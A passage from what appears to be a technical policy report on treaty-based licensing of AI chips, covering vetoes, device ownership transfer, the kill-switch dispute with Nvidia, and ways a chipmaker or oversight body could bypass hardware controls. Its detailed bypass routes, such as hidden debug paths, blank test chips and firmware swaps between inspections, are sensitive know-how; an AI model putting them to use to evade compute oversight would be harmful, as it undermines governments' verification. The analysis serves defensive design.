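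If the approvers signed each three-month update six weeks before the previous one expired, a refusal would leave six weeks for negotiation. A state could still withhold its signature until the final day, but its rivals would have time to prepare.

### The argument for accepting a veto

Aarne and Petrie also consider leaving the veto in place. Each approver could then stop the whole industry, so AI development would continue only with the consent of every major stakeholder. They think some people could see this requirement as justified because AI may have existential consequences for humanity. On that view, a shutdown during a serious disagreement would mean the system was working properly.

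The idea is more practical if the veto covers only chips used for research and development. Chips that run finished models, particularly in critical systems, could fall back to a baseline ruleset that let them keep running those models but blocked research. A state that refused to sign would then halt new training runs without turning off another country's medical software. Aarne and Petrie think a separate system of extensions might be unnecessary if the baseline allowed most ordinary uses.

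That division is hard to enforce. Much of the time in reinforcement learning, a common way to train models, goes to running the model to produce attempts at a task, which looks a lot like ordinary use on the chip. A baseline strict enough to block this kind of training could also interrupt services people depend on.

States could also misuse the veto. A country far behind in AI gains from freezing the leader, whatever it thinks about safety, and so does a country that has found a way to evade the freeze. The leader would foresee this and might not join. A veto over looser limits and larger training runs seems reasonable, since a refusal preserves the status quo, but a veto over whether existing systems may keep running gives too much power to whichever state cares least about those systems.

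### When the oversight body will not sign

In the reference arrangement, the deadlock happens among the members of the oversight body, and its effect depends on which file it blocks. If the members cannot agree on a new usage policy, the old one stays in force and the chips keep working. If the body stops issuing licenses, the chips stop working once their existing licenses run out.

Suppose the licenses on 100,000 chips expire on evenly spread dates and none are renewed. With 6.8-day licenses, about 14,700 chips would stop each day. A training run that needed all of its chips would probably fail on the first day. With three-month licenses, about 1,100 would stop each day, so the members would have more time to settle the argument.

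The voting rule matters more than the license length. If the body of nine states needs six votes to renew each owner's licenses, four states can stop the chips by abstaining. If its software instead renews licenses automatically until six states vote to stop, any four states can keep the chips running. The chips would receive the same signature under either rule.

Automatic renewal seems better for sites the body has already approved. A vote before the first license makes sense for a new site, because a delay there would not interrupt any existing work.

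A court in the country where the body has its offices could also order it to stop signing, perhaps because a chip owner had sued it. A treaty would normally give the body legal immunity, but the local police could still reach its hardware. Keeping license-signing modules in three countries would prevent any single court from stopping the chips, but it would also give three governments a module they could seize and use.

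If the member states dissolved the body, it could not free the chips from licensing as its last act, because the permission table caps the total license balance on a chip at about 68 days of running time. Large-scale work would stop unless a successor took over the keys before the balances ran out.

### When the chipmaker will not sign, or cannot

A chipmaker that refuses to sign does damage more slowly. Its chips keep running on their existing firmware, but owners get no fixes and the oversight body cannot introduce new kinds of rules.

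The body has a few options if a chipmaker will not sign a fix. Suppose a flaw lets owners make a cluster look half its real size. The body could lower the cap from 10,000 chips to 5,000 without the chipmaker. Cheats could then run at most 10,000 chips, although honest owners would be limited to 5,000. The body could also stop licensing that company's chips. This would hurt customers first, but the chipmaker is most likely to listen to them.

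Bankruptcy is harder, because there may be nobody left to persuade. An administrator would treat the signing keys and source code as assets and might sell them to the highest bidder. The treaty should therefore require the chipmaker to deposit the keys and code in advance. The oversight body already needs the source of the policy-reading code to review patches quickly, but it should not receive the chipmaker's key, because it would then hold both parties' keys.

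A better recipient would be an engineering company that the member states had approved beforehand. Several states could each hold a share of the key and release their shares only after a court had declared the chipmaker insolvent. The company would also need engineers who understood the chip, so hiring the chipmaker's former staff would probably matter as much as getting its files.

The chipmaker's home government might forbid the company to help a particular country. An order not to send firmware there would achieve little if the same file were available everywhere else. An order not to sign the firmware would work, but it would also deprive the government's own companies of updates, which helps protect a rival state from such an order.

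A separate export model removes that protection. A government could ban updates for a chip like the H20 and hardly affect anyone at home. The body could refuse to countersign policy-reading code for chip models sold mainly to one country. That rule would be blunt, since some of these models exist only because export controls limit what the chipmaker may sell there, and customers might prefer a vulnerable chip to none.

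### Device ownership transfer

The Open Compute Project's specification for device ownership transfer deals with a more ordinary version of these problems. It concerns commercial owners who add their signature on top of the chipmaker's, and who sometimes lose their keys. Hillier and Zhang give each owner two keys. The signing key approves firmware, and the lock key authorizes changes to the signing key. A chip is always in one of four states:

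| State | Signatures the firmware needs | How the chip leaves this state |
|---|---|---|
| Uninitialized | The chipmaker's | Someone installs an owner's key |
| Volatile | The owner's, plus the chipmaker's if it signs | The owner locks the key in, or the chip loses power |
| Locked | The same, even after a power cut | The owner uses the lock key, or the chipmaker overrides it |
| Disabled | The chipmaker's | The owner uses the lock key, or the chipmaker overrides it |

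"Disabled" here means that the owner has turned off the transfer feature, though the chip still works normally. An owner who does not want to sign firmware can choose this state to prevent an intruder from claiming the chip.

To unlock a chip, the owner requests a challenge from the chip, signs it with the lock key and sends back the signature. The owner chooses whether the challenge is a random number, the chip's own ID or a fixed value. A fixed value is convenient for a company with thousands of chips, but one leaked signature could unlock every chip that used the same key and value.

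Caliptra keeps the owner's keys in a record in ordinary flash memory. To stop anyone from altering the record, the chip authenticates it with a key that depends on a secret unique to the chip and on a row of fuses. The CHIPS Alliance design burns one fuse for each change of state. An odd number of burned fuses means the chip is locked or disabled, and an even number means it is not.

If the fuses show that the chip is locked but the record is missing or damaged, the chip waits at startup to be restored. CHIPS Alliance's *DOT I3C Recovery Protocol* describes two ways to restore it, both through the server's management controller, a small computer that monitors and manages the server.

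One way to restore a chip is to supply a backup of the record. The chip checks the backup with its current secret key, writes it to flash and restarts, without changing any fuses. Because the secret key depends on the fuses, a backup works only on the chip it came from, and only until that chip next changes state. An old backup therefore cannot return control to an owner who has since given up the chip.

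The other is the vendor-authenticated override. The management controller sends the chipmaker's public keys, and the chip compares their hash with the one stored in its fuses. The chip then issues a random 48-byte challenge, which the chipmaker signs with both ECDSA and ML-DSA. If both signatures are valid, the chip burns a fuse and writes an empty record, which leaves the chip with no owner.

Hillier and Zhang include the override for good reasons. One threat they list is a malicious tenant who installs a key and locks it in, which may leave the real owner unable to recover the chip. The ownership system can itself disable a chip, and sometimes only the chipmaker can restore it. An owner who switched off the override and then lost the lock key could be left with a useless device.

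The proposal would also reset the owner's minimum firmware version to the chipmaker's baseline when a chip is transferred. This conflicts with the CHIPS Alliance rule that a new owner inherits the old minimum. The CHIPS Alliance rule is safer for a treaty chip.

### Whether a treaty chip needs an override

An override that erased the oversight body's key would provide a way out of the treaty. Treaty chips would also lack the main reason for having an override. Commercial owners need one because anyone, including a malicious tenant, can be first to install a key. On a treaty chip, the factory would burn the hash of the oversight body's key into the fuses, so a tenant could not replace the key.

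The backup record is worth adopting for a treaty chip, which would also keep changeable records in flash, such as its current policy, that could become corrupted. The owner, the chipmaker and the oversight body could all safely keep copies of the backup, because it can only return the chip to its latest state. The backup should exclude any license balance, or an owner could use up the allowance and then restore it from the backup.

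For faults that a backup couldn't fix, the chip could have a limited repair reset. The reset would erase the current policy and any remaining license balance, but keep the root keys, version floors, list of revoked keys and record of used licenses. The chip would then need a new license and a current policy before doing large-scale work. Without a policy, it would have to stay within its baseline, because otherwise the reset would remove the cap.

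The chipmaker alone could hold the key for this reset, since its technicians do the repairs and the reset gives the owner nothing. The worst abuse would be wiping a customer's remaining allowance. If each reset required a fresh challenge from the chip, doing this remotely would be difficult without help from someone who controlled the server.

An override that replaced a root key should need approval from both parties, as the permission table requires. If either refused, the chip would stay as it was. Some chips would end up as scrap, and the treaty should probably provide for compensating their owners.

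### The argument over kill switches

Governments and companies have been arguing about disabling chips since well before anyone built a licensing system. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the security risks of the H20. According to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies "are already mature". It also said US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. TRT World reports that the regulator relied on three laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

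Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025). The regulator's statement gave no technical evidence of a backdoor. Chinese officials still discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Officials may have had other motives, such as helping Chinese chipmakers, but the episode suggests that suspicion of a kill switch can reduce a company's sales even if no switch exists.

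Nvidia wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." It argued that such controls create single points of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cited the Clipper chip, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. It rejected the comparison with remotely wiping a phone, because the phone's owner controls that feature. It compared a hardwired kill switch to a dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a customer's car.

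This argument is strong against a secret disable command but weaker against licenses. Owners would know about a license system before they bought the chip, and a hacker who stole the license key would find it much harder to stop chips than to run them. But Nvidia's objection to a single point of failure still applies, since the body alone can let every license lapse. Many owners would also like licenses even less than a disable command, because a licensed chip would stop working each week unless an international body renewed its license.

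Nvidia's examples also included medical scanners, air-traffic systems and games consoles. Aarne and Petrie would limit enforcement to specialized AI chips, which would exempt most of these. A hospital that rented time on a large data center would still depend on licensed chips.

In June 2025, before the dispute, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse gave the advocates' best-known answer. They argued that controls should be multilateral, with a quorum approving each change, and that the design should be open source so every party could inspect it. They also wanted chips to check rules locally, because owners might not accept hardware that has to send out details of their work.

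These proposals address the accusation of secrecy well but do less about the risk of shutdown, because a chip that never contacts anybody can still stop working when its firmware expires. Aarne and Petrie address that risk more directly by suggesting that states write protections against abuse into national law or even their constitutions. They also point out that a verification-only system gives governments no new power to restrict anyone's computing. A state that mainly fears having its chips disabled from abroad should probably ask for a verification-only system.

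In 2026, American lawmakers have focused on where chips go. The Chip Security Act would accept facility inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). None of these can turn a chip off. Nvidia has also taken a small step toward location tracking. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Customers run the tool themselves, which fits Nvidia's position that monitoring needs the user's consent but means the tool would be little use against a smuggler.

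A bill from July 2026 proposes kill switches for AI models, not chips. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order that models costing at least $100 million to train be slowed or shut down, with fines of up to $20 million a day, according to James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. A developer could presumably comply by turning off its own software, with no change to the chips.

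Nvidia's political position has weakened since then. On 30 November it announced a new national security team that will assess the risks of its products and customers (Yildirim 2026, *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings*). Three days later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Huang maintained that the company had complied with export controls.

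The same day, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defense bill. The most important, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). A sales ban doesn't affect chips that smugglers have already delivered, so if smuggling continues, lawmakers may become more interested in switching chips off remotely. That would make the Chinese regulator's suspicion harder to dismiss, and it would be harder to persuade Beijing to accept a shared key.

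## Whether the chipmaker alone could bypass the oversight body

In the simplest published design, from *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, the chipmaker could bypass the regulator on its own. The design stores the regulator's public key inside the firmware file, which the chipmaker signs. That signature stops the chip's owner from changing the key, but the chipmaker could substitute its own key, sign the new file, and issue licenses that its chips would accept as the regulator's. It could also delete the license check.

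Petrie suggests that several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, might have to sign each license. That limits the damage if a thief steals one regulator's key. It doesn't stop the chipmaker from bypassing the regulators if the list of regulators is in the same firmware file.

Petrie's design made sense as a quick way to enforce US export controls against chip owners, because the US government can punish an American chipmaker that cheats. A rival state would not have that power over the chipmaker. Petrie also warns that a single employee might add a backdoor or make a modified version of the firmware, even if the company never decided to cheat.

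### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia once lifted one of its own restrictions by accident. In February 2021 it launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for games, with a limiter that halved the card's speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, to stop miners from buying up the cards. Less than a month later, Nvidia released a test version of its driver, the software that controls the card, without the complete limiter. The cards accepted it because Nvidia's signature was genuine, according to *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021).

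An Nvidia spokesman said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development", as quoted in TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?* Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people already had copies, and the driver had no expiry date. Some other checks still worked, such as one for the narrow data connections common in mining machines.

The repair covered only new cards. Smith (2021) reported in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* that cards shipped from mid-May needed driver version 466.27 or later. Smith guesses that Nvidia burned a fuse or two to make the new cards reject older startup firmware, so that the newer firmware could enforce the driver requirement. The faulty driver, 470.05, was older than 466.27 but had a higher number because Nvidia numbers its development branches separately. A card that compared only those numbers would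 have accepted the faulty driver, which is one reason to keep security version numbers separate from release numbers.

The next removal was apparently deliberate. In October 2022 a new driver removed the limiter from the RTX 30 series without mention in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). In a test in PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, one card's mining speed rose from 75 million to more than 103 million calculations a second.

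Nvidia broke no agreement when its 2021 driver disabled its cryptocurrency-mining limiter, because it had not promised the limiter to anyone outside the company. But a chip can check only who signed a file, not whether the signer made a mistake or changed its mind. A second signer that tested each release would probably have caught the fault, since two technology websites confirmed it just by running the driver. Chipmakers could also sign internal builds with a development key that chips on sale reject.

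### Moving the body's key into hardware

If the hash of the oversight body's key is in fuses or the boot ROM, new firmware cannot replace it. Inspectors also have one fixed value to check instead of a new file with every release. But the chipmaker still writes the code that enforces the policy. That code could verify the body's signature and then fail to apply the cap, or it could never use the key.

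To keep the chipmaker from acting alone to bypass the oversight body, the reference arrangement requires the body to countersign the code that reads the policy. The boot ROM enforces this requirement, so the chipmaker cannot remove it with an update.

| Arrangement | Could the chipmaker bypass the body with its own signature? | What else it could try |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware-and-policy split, with the body's key in firmware | Yes, by replacing the key | It needs nothing else |
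| The same split, with the key in fuses | Yes, by ignoring the key | It needs nothing else |
| The same split, with countersigned policy-reading code | Only if its other firmware can control or mislead that code | False counts, or another processor |
| Joint signing | No | A harmful change that the body's reviewers miss |
| Two-processor split | No, if the relevant traffic passes through the guarantee processor | A path around the guarantee processor |
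| States-only signing | No, because the chip does not accept its signature | A flaw in code that it writes for the states |

Under every arrangement, a chipmaker could also build a bypass into the circuits or sell chips that never had the body's key.

### Going around a guarantee processor

A guarantee processor watches the accelerator's traffic directly, so false reports from the accelerator's firmware would not change what it sees.

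Petrie and Aarne describe how guarantee processors could also control cluster size. Before a job starts, the owner declares which chips will exchange data. Each guarantee processor asks an outside authority to approve its list of recipients, creates a random session key, and sends that key only to the approved chips. It then encrypts everything it sends. The chipmaker could release accelerator firmware designed to connect 20,000 chips, but chips outside the approved cluster could not read the data they received.

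The protection covers only the path where the guarantee processor sits. An Nvidia H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes a second with nearby chips over direct links, and 128 gigabytes a second with the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the network traffic would take about 0.5% of the chip's computing power, compared with 3% for the direct links and 11% for the memory.

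The network is the cheapest place to put the guarantee processor, but a processor there would miss data that chips exchange over direct links. This hardly matters under a 10,000-chip cap if the links connect only the 72 chips in one rack. A chipmaker could bypass the processor by extending the links across a building, so the oversight body would have to approve changes to the cabling.

None of this helps if the chipmaker also signs the guarantee processor's firmware or can secretly alter its circuits.

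### Can an unlocked or unfinished chip do large-scale work?

When someone unlocks debug access, Caliptra wipes its secret keys and replaces its secret seed with a publicly known test value. It also marks its certificates to show the debug state, so an unlocked chip cannot easily pass for a normal one.

Caliptra relies on the rest of the chip to signal whether debug access is open. CHIPS Alliance requires the surrounding circuits to put Caliptra into its debug state whenever they enter theirs, but the chipmaker designs those circuits. A dishonest chipmaker could open the main processors to debugging while still signaling to Caliptra that debug access was locked.

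Requiring both parties to sign each unlock order, and disabling the unlocked chip's fast links, would prevent the chipmaker from using the official unlock process to bypass the oversight body. The chip should have no repair override that erases the body's key, and its reports should show any change of control, as OpenTitan's do when an owner unlocks a chip for transfer. The remaining risk is a debug path hidden in the circuits, which inspectors could find only by studying the design.

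Development chips may be easier to misuse than finished ones. OpenTitan's *SoC Debug Control* has a separate category for blank chips, whose fuses have not been burned, and engineers can freeze these chips and copy out their memory. A blank Caliptra chip will start even if the chipmaker's keys do not match its fuses, and it skips the version check. Blank chips come off the same production line as finished ones, so a chipmaker could set aside 20,000 and call them test parts.

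To stop the chipmaker from bypassing the oversight body, a chip's circuits could keep its fast links off until the factory had burned in and locked the hash of the body's key. Engineers need to test those links, so the body might allow 500 registered samples with working links and witness their destruction afterward. The chipmaker could misuse these samples, but 500 would be far too few to exceed the cap.

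### Can the chipmaker switch off the version floor?

According to CHIPS Alliance's fuse map, the fuse that turns off Caliptra's check against old firmware can be burned in the field as well as at the factory. A chipmaker could therefore burn it for a favored customer long after selling the chips.

A treaty chip could omit the fuse. If the chipmaker wanted to keep the standard design, the chip could instead block large-scale work whenever the fuse was burned. Even without a version floor, the policy-reading code would still need the oversight body's signature, so the customer could load only versions the body had once approved. The damage would depend on the worst flaw in any of those versions.

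### Can other processors override the policy-reading code?

Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain between 10 and 40 small processors. One of them, the GPU System Processor, has "full access to everything in the GPU", according to a description quoted by Petrie and Aarne. If the chipmaker alone signed this processor's firmware, an update could alter the policy-reading code in memory after the boot ROM had checked it, or start a job without consulting that code.

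Caliptra's "go" signal does not prevent a bypass by itself, because the surrounding circuits must hold each program back until the signal arrives. CHIPS Alliance recommends how to build those circuits but leaves their design to each company, so the signal's usefulness depends on how the chipmaker designs them.

The body would need a complete map of which processors can write to which parts of memory. With that map, the locked memory limits that confine urgent patches would also protect the policy-reading code from most processors. Any processor that must have full memory access would need countersigned firmware too. On a chip with dozens of processors, that could put much of the firmware under the body's review and bring back the delays of joint signing. It would be better to design future chips so that no processor has such broad access.

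Some components around the chip, such as network controllers, can come from other companies that sign their own firmware. This makes a secret bypass harder for the chipmaker, but the oversight body then has to deal with more firms.

### Can the chipmaker falsify the meter or the reports?

The countersigned code should count operations itself, using hardware counters, and accept no totals from ordinary firmware. Petrie would also tie the usage checks to operations the chip must perform often, so no program can avoid the checks. But the chipmaker designs the counters and could leave one kind of operation uncounted.

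Power use would expose a large lie about the number of chips. Petrie and Aarne give a maximum of 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200, so 10,000 chips would use up to 12 megawatts and 20,000 would use up to 24. A 5% undercount would be much harder to spot. Total power use also doesn't show whether 20,000 chips are working as one cluster or two.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own table of the chips' public keys. This would expose a chipmaker that vouched for a nonexistent chip, because the chip's key would be missing from the other parties' tables.

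A genuine chip can also sign a false measurement. CHIPS Alliance's threat table for Caliptra includes manipulated measurements supplied by the rest of the chip, but lists no countermeasure for them. The oversight body would therefore have to inspect the circuits that take the measurements.

A chipmaker might also give a customer firmware that disables the cap, for use between inspections. The customer could install it without restarting the chip and put the normal version back before the next report. Caliptra has a defense against this. Each time its firmware changes, it updates a running record:

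r_new = H(r_old || m),

where H is a hash function and m is the hash of the new firmware. Going from version A to B to C gives a different record from going straight from A to C, and version B cannot erase its own entry. Caliptra keeps similar records for other programs on the chip.

Cutting the power clears the record, so a customer could hide the swap by restarting the chip. The body should therefore demand reports at random times, so that a chip running the forbidden version would either have to report it or fail to respond. Aarne and Petrie also propose that chips log when they are switched on and off, and that owners explain any gaps.

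### Could the design contain a hidden flaw?

A dishonest designer could add a weakness that looks like a mistake. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency did this to two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They also point out that commercial chip companies hurry to release products and cut corners on security testing. A designer could therefore plausibly claim that a deliberate weakness was a mistake.

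The proposed remedy is for engineers from states that distrust one another to work on the design together, justifying each choice in detail and questioning any that seemed worse than the alternatives. This is practical for a guarantee processor or a small block like Caliptra, but a whole GPU is far too large, and its maker would object.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest running some of the enforcement logic on a reconfigurable chip (an FPGA). Anyone could audit the published configuration, and the chip's regular structure might make physical changes easier to find. Engineers could choose among several configurations that do the same job, so a saboteur at the factory would not know which circuit to attack.

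### Can the chipmaker sell chips without the body's key?

A chipmaker that cannot defeat the check might make the same chip without it. Aarne and Petrie propose registering and randomly inspecting chip factories, AI chips and data centers, and registering some chipmaking equipment. The chips to track are a small share of total production. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* reports that high-end data center AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips made in 2023, or under one in 400,000.

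Chips sold before the treaty would need a census. Aarne and Petrie would base it on chipmakers' records and any existing government registries. A chipmaker could falsify its records, so the oversight body should compare them with the foundry's production figures and customers' purchases. Owners might have to return some older chips for retrofitting.

A state with its own chip industry could still start making unrestricted chips, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the treaty devices would not stop it. They expect intelligence agencies to search satellite images for unexplained buildings and to look for companies that may be fronts, much as agencies have helped find undeclared nuclear sites.

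### Public logs of signed firmware

If the chipmaker must publish a record of every firmware image it signs, it cannot secretly give one customer a special version. The record could be a public log of each image's hash, version number, purpose and signers. Browsers such as Chrome already require evidence that website certificates have been recorded in similar logs.

The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one value, the root hash, remains. Changing or removing any entry changes the root hash. Proving that an image is in a log of N entries takes about log₂ N hashes. For 1,024 entries, that is ten SHA-384 hashes, or 480 bytes.

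A dishonest operator could keep two logs, one for inspectors and another for a favored customer's chips. Independent witnesses can prevent this by signing each new root hash only after they have checked that it extends the last log they saw. If k of n witnesses must sign, two conflicting logs would need at least

2k − n

witnesses to sign both. With seven of nine, five witnesses would have to cheat. With five of nine, one would be enough. As with other voting thresholds, a higher one makes obstruction easier. Under a seven-of-nine rule, three witnesses could hold up an urgent patch.

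Inspectors could compare the hashes in attestation reports with the public log. This requires no new hardware but reveals a bypass only if the reports are accurate. Alternatively, the boot ROM could reject any image that arrives without proof of its log entry and the witnesses' signatures, so a secret image would not start. The ROM would need the witnesses' public keys, and seven ML-DSA signatures would add about 32 kilobytes to each image.

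Even in the second version, the chipmaker can openly publish a harmful image, and the image's hash doesn't show what the code does. Somebody still has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the same file. The main advantage is that a suspicious entry stays public. If the log contained a version that no customer admitted to using, the oversight body could ask the chipmaker why it had signed that version.

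### Which defenses prevent a bypass

A bypass can succeed because enough people conspire or because one person deceives the rest.

| Defense | Prevents or reveals? | Fewest people needed to defeat it by conspiracy | Could one person defeat it by deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countersigned firmware | Prevents | One person able to get the chipmaker's signature, plus enough officials to produce the body's | Yes, if the reviewers miss a harmful change |
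| Separate guarantee processor | Prevents, for traffic that passes through it | Enough people to sign its firmware | Yes, if a designer hides a flaw in it |
| Open designs | Reveals | One designer, plus every reviewer who notices the flaw | Yes, if nobody notices |
| Public log that inspectors check | Reveals | One person who can sign, the log's operator and five of nine witnesses | Yes, by falsifying the chips' reports |
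| Public log that chips check | Prevents secret images | The same group | Yes, by logging a harmful image that looks routine |

Suppose each person who knows about a conspiracy has an independent 10% chance of exposing it within a year. A two-person conspiracy would stay secret for the year 81% of the time, a 10-person conspiracy 35%, and a 20-person conspiracy 12%. This is a reason to prefer defenses that take many people to defeat, though the calculation doesn't apply to a lone engineer who tells nobody.

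Countersigned firmware and a public log work well together because the countersignature lets reviewers stop a bad image before it runs, and the log makes it hard for the chipmaker and a few officials to approve one in secret. A guarantee processor would protect better than either against malicious accelerator firmware, but it needs new or modified hardware. Open designs make all of these defenses easier to check, though publishing a design does not ensure that any expert will read it closely.

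### A chipmaker under government orders

The assumption that people act independently fails when a government orders them to bypass the oversight body. The chipmaker's home government could tell it to exempt the state's own data centers, forbid staff to mention it, and promise to protect them from prosecution. Fear of losing customers might restrain a chipmaker acting alone, but a government in an arms race may care less about sales.

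*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* notes that the AI chip supply chain depends on a few companies, including Nvidia for design, TSMC for manufacturing and ASML for equipment, and that most are in countries allied with the United States. A foundry that noticed an altered design might therefore face pressure from the same bloc as the chipmaker. Aarne and Petrie also warn that governments' influence over their own companies makes it hard to prove that no secret state data center exists.

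Counting governments makes more sense than counting people for this threat. The home government would have to influence the body's staff as well as the chipmaker to get secret policy-reading code past the countersignature. It would need help from witnesses in at least four other states to hide an image from a log with witnesses in nine. A hidden flaw in the chip's circuits might require only the chipmaker's cooperation, so a careful government would probably choose that route.

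The chipmaker could split its signing key between offices in two countries, so that no single government could order a signature. A government could still order the chipmaker to change the chip's design. A rival state's best protection is a guarantee processor made by its own bloc, because the chipmaker could not reprogram it, even under orders.

A signed firmware image that exempts chips from licensing would be lasting evidence, because anyone who obtained a copy could show that the chipmaker's key had signed it. The body might respond by refusing licenses for the state's other chips, since the exempted ones would no longer need any. An innocent chipmaker would find it much harder to prove that it had never signed such an image. A log that every chip checks would help, because an image missing from the log could not run.

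### When the body acts without the chipmaker

The oversight body could also misuse its position by withholding licenses or giving a friendly state more of them. In the reference arrangement, it cannot load code without the chipmaker's signature, so it could not turn the chips into listening devices.

Under a two-processor split, the body alone signs the firmware for the guarantee processor, which can read everything that enters or leaves the accelerator. Without the chipmaker's approval, the body could issue a malicious update that sends an owner's model weights to a member state. States-only signing would give the states similar power over all the chip's firmware. The arrangements that best protect the body from the chipmaker therefore leave owners more exposed to the body.

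The body's firmware should go into the public log too, with source code that owners can read and rebuild before they install an update. The treaty could also require the chipmaker to countersign any code on the guarantee processor that can send data out, so that spying on owners would require both parties to cooperate. A chipmaker might use that veto to delay rules it disliked, so the veto should cover only the code that handles outgoing data, not the code that enforces the cap.
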